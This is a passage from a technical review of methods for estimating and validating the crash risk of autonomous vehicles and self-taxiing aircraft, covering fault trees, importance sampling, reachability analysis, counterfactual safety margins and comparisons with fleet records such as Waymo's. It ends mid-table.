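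The Leeds simulations show this kind of failure. At the junction with the most recorded crashes, the estimate based on the machine-learning drivers' near misses was between 2 and 4 crashes a year. But the simulated drivers crashed 27 times in five hours, equivalent to 47,304 crashes a year. The estimate was plausible for human drivers but more than 10,000 times too low for the simulated ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the excess crashes to a shortage of crashes in the training data. A robotaxi has far more safeguards than a traffic simulation, so the size of the error does not carry over to robotaxis, but the example shows that a learned driver can have human-like near misses and a very different crash rate.

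They also tested two simulated drivers that follow fixed rules. These drivers' near misses clustered around a few values instead of forming a smooth curve, and every prediction was either zero or statistically invalid. A prediction of zero was wrong for Leeds but correct for the simulated drivers, because their rules prevent them from crashing.

Waymo's record allows a rough test, with real vehicles, of how well airbag deployments predict serious crashes. The human benchmark has about 58 crashes with a serious or fatal injury for every 437 with an airbag deployment. Waymo's cars had about 80 crashes with an airbag deployment, so at the human ratio about 11 would have been serious. They had about 3, and if 11 were the true average, a count that low would occur less than 1% of the time. A likely reason is that violent intersection crashes fell much more than rear-end ones. Empty cars and unconfirmed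 injuries may also explain some of the difference.

In this case the human ratio overestimated the danger, but it would underestimate it for a fleet that rarely has minor collisions but sometimes fails to see pedestrians. Analysts should therefore treat a human ratio as a starting assumption and check it against the fleet's own crashes, separately for each type of encounter.

A large fleet can now quickly check a near-miss model's predictions for the more common outcomes. Waymo's fleet is expected to have about 34 injury crashes in three months of driving, with a 95% range of roughly 23 to 45, so a model that predicted 70 would clearly be wrong by the end of that period. The same driving would produce about 0.6 serious crashes, so if a model predicted 2 every three months, a year of data could easily fail to show that it was wrong.

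## Estimating risk from models and simulation

A system still in development has no crashes or near misses to count, so its developers have to estimate its risk from a model. A fault tree combines the failure probabilities of components into the probability of an accident. A simulation puts the whole system through many random encounters and counts the accidents. Reachability analysis and formal proof establish whether an accident is possible under stated assumptions, but not how often one would occur.

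### Fault trees and bow-tie diagrams

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and works back through the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen together. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If failures A and B are independent, the gates give:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

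Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian if either its camera or its lidar (a laser scanner) detects them, and each sensor misses 1.1 pedestrians in 1,000. The AND gate gives a probability of about 1.2 in a million that both sensors miss a given pedestrian.

Now suppose most of the misses happen in fog. In clear weather, which accounts for 99% of encounters, each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000. In fog, each misses 1 in 10. Each sensor's average is still 1.1 in 1,000. But in fog both sensors miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 100, so across all weather they both miss 1 in 10,000. The fault tree's estimate was therefore too low by a factor of 83. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness makes the error larger, because multiplying the averages gives about 1.3 in a billion, while the true figure is 1 in 100,000.

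An analyst can fix this by calculating the tree separately for fog and clear weather, but only if they know that fog matters. Sensors can also share a power supply, a software library or a gap in their training data.

*Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a presentation by the safety company Edge Case Research, argues that a single failure probability suits hardware but not software or machine learning. It proposes giving each component a histogram, for example of the time between its violations, and drawing random values from the histograms to calculate the result at the top of the fault tree. The histograms show the uncertainty in each input, but drawing the camera's and the lidar's values separately still treats them as independent. The presentation also acknowledges that a tree may omit conditions that nobody knew could trigger a failure.

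A bow-tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right, with the barriers that could stop each path. The same cause can both trigger the event and disable a barrier against its consequences. Suppose the event is a car entering a closed lane, and emergency braking normally fails to protect a worker 1 time in 100. If low sun blinding the camera causes one entry in five, and the blinded camera also makes the braking fail half the time, the braking fails in 10.8% of entries. A diagram that treats braking as an independent barrier understates the harm by a factor of about 11.

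When a risk estimate is the product of several inputs, errors in those inputs multiply too. In *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023) simulate air taxis and estimate collisions by multiplying the number of near mid-air collisions by two factors. The first is the chance that such an event is a collision, about 0.005, which they took from simulated traffic with no intervention. The second is a risk ratio for onboard collision avoidance, also 0.005, which they calculated from another study's results. Together, these factors give one expected collision for about every 40,000 near mid-air collisions.

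Both factors could be far too low. All the simulated aircraft fly at the same height, and the thresholds are 150 metres for a near mid-air collision and 10 metres for a collision. If aircraft crossed at random, about 10/150 (6.7%) of near mid-air collisions would be collisions, which is 13 times the figure used. Air taxis on fixed routes do not cross at random, so the lower figure may be right for them. The borrowed risk ratio could be too low because traffic management removes the easier conflicts first, and the ones that remain may be harder for the onboard system to resolve. If each factor is three times too low, the collision estimate is nine times too low.

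### Accident probabilities from simulated encounters

A simulation of the complete system can capture many of these dependencies without anyone listing them. It needs an encounter model, which is a probability model of how aircraft or road users behave when they are close together. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes how researchers built such models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One network draws the starting positions, speeds and heights, and preserves relations between them, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. A second network moves the aircraft forward step by step. If air traffic control is in contact with the aircraft, the model draws both aircraft's paths together, because the controller's instructions link them. For new types of aircraft with no flight records, researchers rely on expert judgement.

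The simplest way to use the model is to draw encounters at their natural frequencies and count the accidents. If each run has a probability p of ending in an accident, n runs produce np accidents on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error is therefore:

√(np) / np = 1 / √(np)

Estimating a small probability p with a relative standard error of 10% requires np = 100, where n is the number of simulation runs. For a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million runs, and the 95% interval is still about ±20%.

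### Importance sampling and its weights

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Let P(x) be the real probability of encounter x, and q(x) the probability with which the simulator draws it. Let I(x) be 1 if the encounter ends in an accident and 0 if it does not. The accident probability is:

p = Σ P(x) · I(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x) / q(x)] · I(x)

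The second sum is an average over encounters drawn from q, in which each accident counts as P(x)/q(x) instead of 1. This ratio is the weight, w(x). The estimate from n runs is:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · I(xᵢ)

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 1 of every 100 such cases, so the crash probability is one in a million per trip. If the simulator puts a dangerous cut-in into half of its runs, each resulting crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 100 crashes will occur in 20,000 runs, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is again one in a million. Plain sampling would need 5,000 times as many runs to reach the same 10% error.

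For a long drive, the weight is the product of the ratios at every moment when the simulator changed someone's behaviour, so weights can differ by many orders of magnitude and a few crashes may dominate the estimate.

The method is unbiased as long as the simulator can draw every encounter that leads to failure, a condition that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) sets out. But a simulator can meet this condition and still give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a pedestrian also steps out from behind a van on 1 trip in 100,000, and the same car hits 40% of these pedestrians. This adds 4 crashes per million trips and brings the true total to 5.

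The simulator still exaggerates only the cut-ins, so about 96% of the time, 20,000 runs will include no such pedestrian, and the analyst will get an estimate near 1 per million with a reported error of 10%. In the other 4%, the car hits a pedestrian in a run without a cut-in. That run has a weight of 2, so the estimate jumps to about 100 per million. The average over many repetitions is correct, but an analyst usually does the experiment once.

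Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that importance sampling can greatly underestimate the probability of failure while reporting a small error, even in a very simple problem. They describe the environment by one number with a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if the number is too high or too low. For example, suppose it fails above 4 and below −3, and the analyst samples around 4. Then 10,000 runs give an estimate about 44 times too low, with a reported error of about 2%, because only about one run in 800 billion would fall below −3.

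Automatic ways of choosing the sampling distribution have the same weakness. The cross-entropy method, for instance, repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution towards the worst cases found so far, so it can concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) calls the result "undiagnosed under-estimation".

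Arief and colleagues train a classifier to draw a boundary that encloses all the failures and some safe cases, then estimate the probability of everything inside it, which gives an upper limit on the accident probability. This assumes that making conditions worse never turns a failure into a safe outcome. That can be false in traffic, where a driver who runs a red light fast enough may clear the junction before the other car arrives. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) instead develops an estimator with guaranteed error bounds for a finite number of runs.

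### What the driving experiments found

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre near the car under test. They trained only on moments when a crash was possible, discarding more than 99% of the steps in the highway simulations. They then counted how many tests each method they compared needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, and repeated the exercise with a real car driving on test tracks among virtual vehicles.

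| Test | Plain sampling | Importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The evidence is best for the first row. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million plain tests of that drive and found that the two crash rates matched. The figures for the real car have no such check, because it would take an impractical 25 million laps of a test track. The check matters because one of their own samplers underestimated the crash rate, which they could detect only by comparing it with the plain result. The table also leaves out the computing needed to train the sampler.

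Several of the same researchers published a more realistic test in October 2026, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 attempted laps of a simulated test town with signalised junctions and roundabouts. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles.

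The system crashed so often that it hardly needed an accelerated test, because plain simulation would reach a 10% error after about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, plain simulation would need 33 million miles, and the Autoware result does not show how accurate the sampler would be for such a car.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), explains how the simulated drivers make mistakes. Each driver has a small chance of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. The researchers adjusted the frequency of each type of error until the mix of crashes resembled real records. The simulated human crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, close to the recorded 3.00, and they present this as confirmation that the simulation is realistic. The agreement is weaker evidence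 than it looks, because they had tuned the errors to crash records. It also doesn't show that people would make the same mistakes around a driverless car.

The simulator chooses which manoeuvres to make more common by estimating how likely each would be to cause a crash if a human were driving the car under test. But a driving system can fail where a human would not. Autoware, for example, stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going. If such failures cause crashes, the simulator's estimates give little basis for sampling them more often.

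A more basic problem is that the published formula for the sampler gives zero probability to any manoeuvre that the human stand-in would survive, which would violate the condition for an unbiased estimate. The accompanying text describes a mixture with normal driving, which would satisfy that condition, so the error may be only in the formula.

The test was still useful for finding faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a car that had edged in, and then got stuck. This happened only at certain relative positions of the two cars, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers corrected the fault after the researchers reported it.

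Some methods search for failures without estimating how often they occur. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested how a commercial driverless truck's planning software responded when another vehicle cut in. They added random errors to the other vehicle's perceived position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing, which learns which errors cause crashes, produced collisions in 95% of its runs. A second method, which learns to generate a variety of failures, produced them in 3%.

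Neither percentage is an accident probability, because both methods chose errors to cause crashes and the study did not reweight the results to natural frequencies. By the rule of 3, the 2,000 plain runs put the collision probability under the assumed errors below 1.5 per 1,000 runs. The method with the 95% rate was less informative than the other, since its collisions tended to follow one pattern and required much less likely errors. The other method found nine collisions in 300 runs. Warner and colleagues judged that the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of them and attributed the other five to the planner.

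### Worst cases from reachability and proof

Sampling can miss a failure no matter how many simulations are run. Reachability analysis avoids this by calculating every state a system could reach within a given time, under stated limits on its motion and its surroundings. If none of these states is unsafe, an accident is impossible within that time under those limits.

Suppose a drone hovers 10 metres from a wall, and a gust can push it at up to 2 metres per second for 3 seconds before the controller corrects. The drone can drift up to 6 metres, so its worst-case margin is 4 metres. If a gust can push it at up to 4 metres per second, then in the worst case it drifts 12 metres and hits the wall, but the calculation doesn't show how often that would happen.

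The set also grows quickly with time. A car travelling at 20 m/s that may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s² could be anywhere along a 5.5-metre stretch of road after one second, and anywhere along a 79-metre stretch after four. A driverless car that had to stay clear of every place another car could reach could hardly move in traffic. Stricter assumptions shrink the set, but then the guarantee no longer covers drivers who break them.

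Formal proof can also establish properties of software. Researchers have compressed the decision tables of ACAS X, the intended successor to the airliner collision-avoidance system TCAS, into neural networks. Verification tools can check whether such a network always advises a climb when both aircraft are in level flight and the other aircraft is below. A successful check covers every state in the specified range, which no number of simulated encounters could do. It does not guarantee that the sensors have located the other aircraft correctly or that the pilot will follow the advice.

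### The counterfactual safety margin

A recorded trip can also supply the starting point for a model. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness*, a study by ETH Zürich and the reinsurer Swiss Re, take a scene in which nothing went wrong and ask how badly other road users would have had to behave to cause a collision. They replay the scene in simulation with one kind of misbehaviour at increasing intensity, λ. The counterfactual safety margin is:

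λ* = the smallest λ for which P(collision in the replayed scene) > ε

Here ε is a small probability that keeps a single unusual run from deciding the result. If no tested intensity passes this threshold, the margin is recorded as larger than the maximum tested.

For example, suppose a robotaxi is stopped at a red light when a driver approaches from behind at 10 m/s. The driver can brake at 5 m/s², so needs 10 metres to stop. If the driver looks away when 25 metres remain, the cars will collide if the distraction lasts more than 1.5 seconds. The scene's margin for distraction is therefore 1.5 seconds.

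Zanardi and colleagues defined five kinds of misbehaviour:

| Misbehaviour | Intensity |
|---|---|
| Aggressive driving | a setting in the driver model, from 0 to 1 |
| Distraction | time without new observations, up to 5 seconds |
| Ignoring stop signs or red lights | probability of doing so |
| Slow reflexes | delay before the driver sees a change |
| Not noticing the automated car | 1 divided by the distance at which they notice it |

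They tested the idea on public traffic scenarios, using simulated drives instead of real recordings. Across 100 scenes, collision probability rose on average with the intensity of the misbehaviour, although in some scenes very severe misbehaviour avoided a crash. They then weakened the car under test, either by delaying its observations by 0.2 seconds or by limiting its sight to 10 metres. The measure generally showed smaller safety margins for both weakened versions than for the original, as a useful measure should.

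Margins were less useful for comparing fast and slow roads. Across 100 scenes of each kind, the margins did not differ markedly, but the simulated injuries were clearly worse on the fast roads, so an insurer that compared only margins would have missed most of the extra risk.

An outside assessor can use the method without access to the company's software. The assessor first replays the automated car's recorded path as if the car never reacted, then calculates the best reaction it could have had. The two results are lower and upper bounds on the true margin. But the lower bound assumes that reacting is never worse than doing nothing, which fails when a car swerves into an occupied lane.

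To convert the margin into an accident rate, an analyst must know how often people misbehave at each intensity. If 1 driver in 1,000 looks away for more than 1.5 seconds while approaching a red light, about 1 in 1,000 scenes like the one above would end in a collision. Without such figures, an analyst cannot weigh a margin of 1.5 seconds of distraction against a 20% chance of running a stop sign. The choice of scale also matters. As printed, the range for not noticing the car runs from 0 to 20, and any value above 1 means that the other driver notices the car from less than a metre away. Almost the whole scale therefore describes drivers who notice too late to do anything.

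Zanardi and colleagues suggest using insurance claims and observed driving to build better models of misbehaviour, and say the method still needs rigorous statistical treatment. The method also covers only danger that appears when other people make mistakes. A robotaxi that drives into a closed lane while every worker behaves correctly could still have a large margin for all five.

### What a simulated world leaves out

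The encounter model may have the wrong frequencies. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common in a city as in the model, the crash probability in the earlier example is 2 per million instead of 1, but the reported error is still 10%.

Tests may leave out whole parts of the environment. Feng and colleagues cite a six-layer description of driving environments that includes road layout, temporary changes, moving objects and weather, but their tests mainly cover road layout and moving objects. A lane closure for road work is a temporary change, so a fleet could do well in these tests and still have the fault that led to Waymo's recall.

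Simulated sensors are another weak point. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding vehicles, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by detection failures. Warner and colleagues included sensor errors, with a typical size of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance along the road. They treat this as an upper limit and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe as the simulated one. Their argument covers errors in position, but not cases where a sensor loses the other vehicle completely.

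Other road users may also follow a script. In one of Liu and colleagues' separate tests of basic driving skills, a car cuts in at constant speed and never responds to the vehicle it has cut off. The test is too harsh if a real driver would notice and swerve back, and too easy if a real driver would panic and brake.

### The case for provable probabilistic safety

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining proof with statistics for machines such as cars and robots. Developers would have to prove that the probability of failure is below a set threshold, then lower the threshold as the system improves. The paper argues that ordinary simulation offers no guarantee, while a proof that no accident can happen is not achievable for a car in city traffic. Aviation already uses such thresholds, called target levels of safety.

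Their plan is to use formal proof for the situations simple enough to allow it and sampling for the rest. If proof covers 90% of driving and all the failures lie in the other 10%, the failure probability in that part is ten times the overall figure, and plain sampling needs a tenth as many runs. For the sampled part, developers would have to show that:

estimated risk + sampling error + error in the model of the system + error in the model of its surroundings < threshold

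Suppose the threshold is 3 accidents per million trips, the estimate is 1 and the sampling error is at most 0.2. The two modelling errors must add up to less than 1.8 per million. More runs can reduce the sampling error, but only real-world evidence can limit the other two. Showing that reality differs from the simulation by so little could take about as many real trips as measuring the accident rate directly. He and colleagues acknowledge that the modelling errors are hard to calculate. They suggest ways to estimate them but don't demonstrate any on a working vehicle.

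The formula also assumes that the formally proved part is safe, but that proof depends on a model too. If the model assumes the car can see a pedestrian whom its real sensors miss, accidents can happen inside the supposedly safe region, and the inequality does not account for them.

He et al. suggest that autonomous cars would be ready for large-scale use with a proven crash rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", a level that half the respondents in a survey accepted. They give no time period, so nobody can convert the threshold into a rate per mile. It also limits only average risk, which leaves it open to Koopman and Widen's objection that a low total can hide harm to one group.

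Defenders can fairly reply that ordinary simulation has the same modelling errors and usually reports only the first two terms. Writing out all four lets a regulator see which evidence is missing, which is a good reason to require the full sum in a safety case now, with "unknown" entered where a developer has no figure. But it is too early to accept the sum as proof that a vehicle is safe, because nobody has yet shown how to estimate the last two terms for a car on public roads.

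## Comparing operational and modelled figures

Once a system is in service, its operator can check the model's figures against operational records. An analyst writes down the model's predicted count for a stated amount of operation, waits for the actual count, and calculates how unlikely that count would be if the model were right. If the two counts differ, the analyst looks for the cause and corrects the model. Much of the difficulty is in making sure both figures measure the same thing.

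### Matching the two figures

Suppose a robotaxi developer's model covers 25 million miles of city driving. It predicts that the cars will meet 50,000 closed lanes, enter 1 in 5,000 of them by mistake, and injure someone in 1 of every 100 entries, for a total of 10 entries and 0.1 injuries. To be comparable, the field record has to use the same definition of an entry and cover the same mileage, on similar streets, in similar weather, with the same software version. The analyst should settle all this before seeing the log, because deciding afterwards whether clipping a cone counts as an entry can change the total by several events.

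Figures must also use the same benchmark to be comparable. *TeraSim* (2025) reports that the driving software Autoware crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 simulated miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The October 2026 test of Autoware described earlier found 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The crash rates differ by a factor of only 1.4. The rest of the difference between the two multiples comes from the human benchmark, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in *TeraSim* and 3.00 in the October 2026 test.

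Operating conditions are easy to mismatch because an average hides them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a neural network that finds people in pictures from car cameras. It found 65% of 24,650 labelled people. At that rate it should have missed about 8 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, but it missed 17. (People in the same foggy picture may be missed together, so 22 people could amount to only a few independent observations.)

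The remedy is to predict the misses for each condition separately and add them up. The network missed 35% of people on clear days and 42% on rainy nights. For 1,000 people in each condition, these rates give 769 misses, whereas the overall rate gives 694. If the analyst had used the overall rate, a field count of 769 would look like a fault in the model.

Comparing operational and modelled figures requires knowing how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions occur. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical test of whether two operational design domains are similar. The test compares the outputs that the two domains can produce and, by design, leaves out how often each output occurs. A city with fog on 2 days a year and one with fog on 100 could therefore pass as similar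 but have very different accident rates.

The autonomous-vehicle standard UL 4600 requires developers to tie certain safety measurements to the software configuration that produced them, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024).

### Testing a predicted count

Suppose the robotaxis enter 18 closed lanes instead of 10. If entries are independent and the model is right, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, and the probability of 18 or more is:

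P(18 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−10) · 10^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to 17 = 0.014

A result that unlikely is good evidence against the model, but the calculation assumes that the prediction of 10 is exact and that cars enter closures independently. If the developer thinks the prediction could easily be 30% too high or too low, the probability rises to about 0.06. If cars always entered closures in pairs, the model would predict 5 pairs, and the probability of seeing 9 or more would be 0.07. An analyst who tests 20 independent counts also has about a 25% chance of finding at least one result as unlikely as 0.014, even if every prediction is right.

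The next step is to use the logs to find the cause of the difference. If the cars met 90,000 closures instead of the modelled 50,000, the modelled error rate of 1 in 5,000 was right and only the estimate of closures was too low. If they met 50,000, the software recognises closures less reliably than modelled. The predicted and actual totals can also match by coincidence. For example, 10 entries in 25,000 closures would match the predicted total of 10, but the error rate would be double the modelled one.

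If the cause remains unknown, the analyst can adjust the total. A prediction of 10 with an uncertainty of about 30% carries roughly as much weight as 10 observed events, so averaging it with the 18 entries gives a prediction of 14 for the next 25 million miles. The 18 entries can't then be used to test the model, because they were used to adjust it. Likewise, the crash records that Liu and colleagues used to tune their traffic simulation can't be used to test it. A fair test needs crashes from another place or period. In tuning the simulation, they assumed that crashes rise in proportion to driver errors, which holds only for small changes, so they repeated the adjustment several times.

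The same model predicted 0.1 injuries. A record with no injuries would be almost no evidence in the model's favour, because it would have a probability of 90% if the model were right and 37% if the true risk were ten times higher. It would rule out only underestimates of about thirtyfold or more. Even one injury would not be enough to reject the model, since it would have a 10% chance of happening if the model were right.

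A test that finds no significant difference between simulated and real crash rates can be very weak evidence that they match. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two ways of simulating random variation in human driving with a real crash rate of about 2 per million miles. The simulation using a bell curve produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, where the real rate would give about 71, so that model clearly fails. The simulation using a distribution with more frequent extremes produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, which the paper reports as not significantly different from the real rate. But the published test statistic implies that this simulation covered only about 1.3 million miles and had four crashes, which is compatible with an underlying rate of anywhere from about 0.8 to 8 per million miles.

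The comparison has to use events more frequent than injuries, such as entries into closures or failures of the individual barriers that prevent an accident. These happen often enough to expose an error in the model within months, and they show which part of it is wrong. However, they leave the modelled probability that an entry causes an injury mostly untested. Eighteen entries without an injury are consistent with an injury in up to 15% of entries, compared with 1% in the model. To narrow that range, the operator would have to record how fast each car was going and how close it came to a worker.

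### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* uses the term "false confidence" when a simulator misses failures that happen in reality, and "false alarms" when failures happen only in the simulator. Experiments that repeat the same test in simulation and in reality have found many of both.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulations with track tests of a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. Of 1,294 simulated versions, about 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The researchers tested seven of the versions in 23 runs on a track, using a dummy as the pedestrian.

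| Simulated result | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

The simulator was useful for choosing which tests to run, but it was much less accurate about distances. In one test that was safe in simulation, the closest approach was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres on the track. Another had a simulated distance of 4.78 metres and track distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of that spread arose because a person with a countdown timer had to start the track dummy moving by hand.

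Comparing only the totals would have made the simulation look more accurate than it was. It implied 8 unsafe runs and the track produced 6, but 4 of the simulation's 23 verdicts were wrong. Three were false alarms, and one classed an unsafe run as safe.

The same thing happened in a more extreme form with a small model car. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove the car around an indoor track with two obstacles, one of them on a bend. They tested a modular driving system, which detected obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path, and an end-to-end system, a single neural network that turned camera images into steering commands. They also tried mixed reality, in which a computer adds virtual objects to the car's sensor data as it drives on the real track.

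| Failed runs | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Adding the first two rows gives 4 failures in 13 real runs and 5 in 13 simulated runs. An analyst who saw only these totals would have approved the simulator, although it gave the wrong outcome for every run of the end-to-end system and reproduced none of the modular system's failures.

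Lambertenghi and colleagues then traced the modular system's failures to their cause by bypassing its obstacle detection and giving the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car's failures fell from four to zero, matching the simulation, and the average gap between the real and simulated paths shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The failures had been missing from the simulation because its simulated sensor was too clean. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far for the same throttle, but that mattered much less. The percentages come from a handful of runs with a toy-sized car on one floor, so they won't carry over to a robotaxi, though the method of replacing one component at a time would.

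*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reviews 235 studies, of which only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and crashes. According to the review, even measuring both does not establish that one caused the other.

### Waymo's predictions and its record

Developers also predict crash rates before they release software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides that a new version or a new city is ready, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) summarises the twelve criteria it uses. *Safe to Deploy* also states that Waymo's data after deployment "validate that our predictions manifest the desired outcomes in real life", but it gives no predicted rates alongside that statement, so outsiders can't check it.

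*Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) gives the closest public figures. In 2020, Waymo published 47 contacts with other road users or objects from just over 6 million miles, mostly driven with a safety driver on board. Of these, 18 happened and 29 were simulated to estimate what would probably have happened if the driver had not taken over. In its first million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo recorded 20 contacts, up from under 8 per million miles in the 2020 figures.

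A rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it does not show that the simulations were too optimistic. Waymo never offered the earlier rate as a forecast for the later driving. The 2023 paper stresses that the two sets came from different types of operation, and the software had changed in between. The count also includes very minor contacts. None of the 20 caused a reported injury, and only two were comparable to the crashes in a national database that requires a police report and a towed vehicle. Because the two figures differ in exposure, conditions and software version, nobody can tell which of these produced the gap.

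Waymo's later releases allow a cleaner test, though of a simple projection rather than a simulation. Figures that Waymo published for the period to December 2025 imply about 119 injury crashes in 170.7 million driverless miles. At the same rate, the fleet would have had about 70 more injury crashes in the 100.6 million miles it drove from then to June 2026, with a 95% range of roughly 50 to 90. The June release implies about 60, which is consistent with the projection. For serious crashes, the same method predicts 1.8, and the two releases imply that there were none. Even if the risk had not changed, there would be a 17% chance of seeing no serious crashes.

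This check is retrospective and relies on rounded percentages and a slightly different mix of cities. Waymo could allow a proper check by publishing its predicted count for each severity level before a release, along with the mileage and cities the predictions cover.

### An aircraft that taxis itself

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, compare operational and modelled figures for a single barrier. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a wet runway at 25 knots, at dusk and in poor visibility. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the centreline. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway.

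A bow-tie diagram models the accident. It includes two of the many possible causes, a faulty controller and obscured runway markings, each with a probability of 5%. The barriers include emergency braking and a perception failover, which disengages the neural network when it is no longer reliable.

In 32 flight tests, the failover worked 24 times, so its estimated reliability is 0.75. With the other inputs, this gives a modelled overrun probability of 1.6 in 100,000 taxi operations, which serves as the approved baseline. The operator then relaxes the barrier to clear the runway faster, letting the aircraft drift further from its proper position before the network disengages. In the next 10 operations, the failover fails 4 times by the original standard. Denney and Pai insist on that standard because a relaxed definition of failure would hide the change.

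They update the estimate by adding the new results to the old:

reliability = (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714

They also raise the probability of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%, since the failover can fail only when it is needed. The modelled overrun probability becomes 2.39 in 100,000, 1.49 times the baseline. The official risk category does not change, because it comes from a matrix that sorts probabilities into five broad bands, and both values fall into the same band.

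If the model simply multiplies the probabilities along each path, the weaker failover raises the risk from obscured markings by only 14%, while the higher estimate of how often markings are obscured raises it by 33%. An operator who looked only at the final ratio of 1.49 could blame the failover for an increase that comes mostly from the higher estimate.

The example also counts the same ten operations in two ways. It assumes the failover had to act in all ten and succeeded in six, but it counts the markings as obscured only in the four where the failover failed. If the markings were obscured in all ten, a rough recalculation gives a ratio to the baseline of about 2.1. If they were obscured in only four, the failover failed every time it had to act, and the ratio is about 1.7. The log therefore needs to record when a barrier had to act as well as when it failed.

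With only ten operations, a failover that still worked 75% of the time would have a 22% chance of failing four or more times. But the 32 old tests were done before the operator relaxed the barrier, so including them may make the new version look more reliable than it is. The ten new operations alone give a reliability of 60%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 88%.

### Practical drift and the missing target

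Relaxing one barrier may do little harm. Practical drift happens when an organisation keeps making such changes, each for a sensible reason, and each looks safe because no accidents have occurred. The system ends up running at a higher risk than anyone approved.

Later in Denney and Pai's example, the operator also allows a larger deviation from the centreline and applies the emergency brakes later, to fit more aircraft onto the runway. Braking now works about 96% of the time, and the modelled overrun probability rises to 24 in 100,000, 15 times the baseline. Yet in 1,000 taxi operations under these conditions, there would still be a 79% chance of no overrun, so the operator would learn of the drift from accident records far too late. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the ratio to the baseline over time, so that a steady rise becomes visible while each step is still small.

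A ratio to the approved baseline also has a weakness, because it depends on the baseline having been acceptable. The example has a target level of safety of one overrun per million taxi operations. That target covers all taxiing, so it cannot fairly be compared directly with the figure of 1.6 in 100,000, which applies only to wet runways at dusk. Denney and Pai assume that 10% of taxiing takes place in these conditions and set a target of 1 in 100,000 for them.

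| Stage | Overruns per 100,000 operations | Ratio to baseline | Ratio to specific target |
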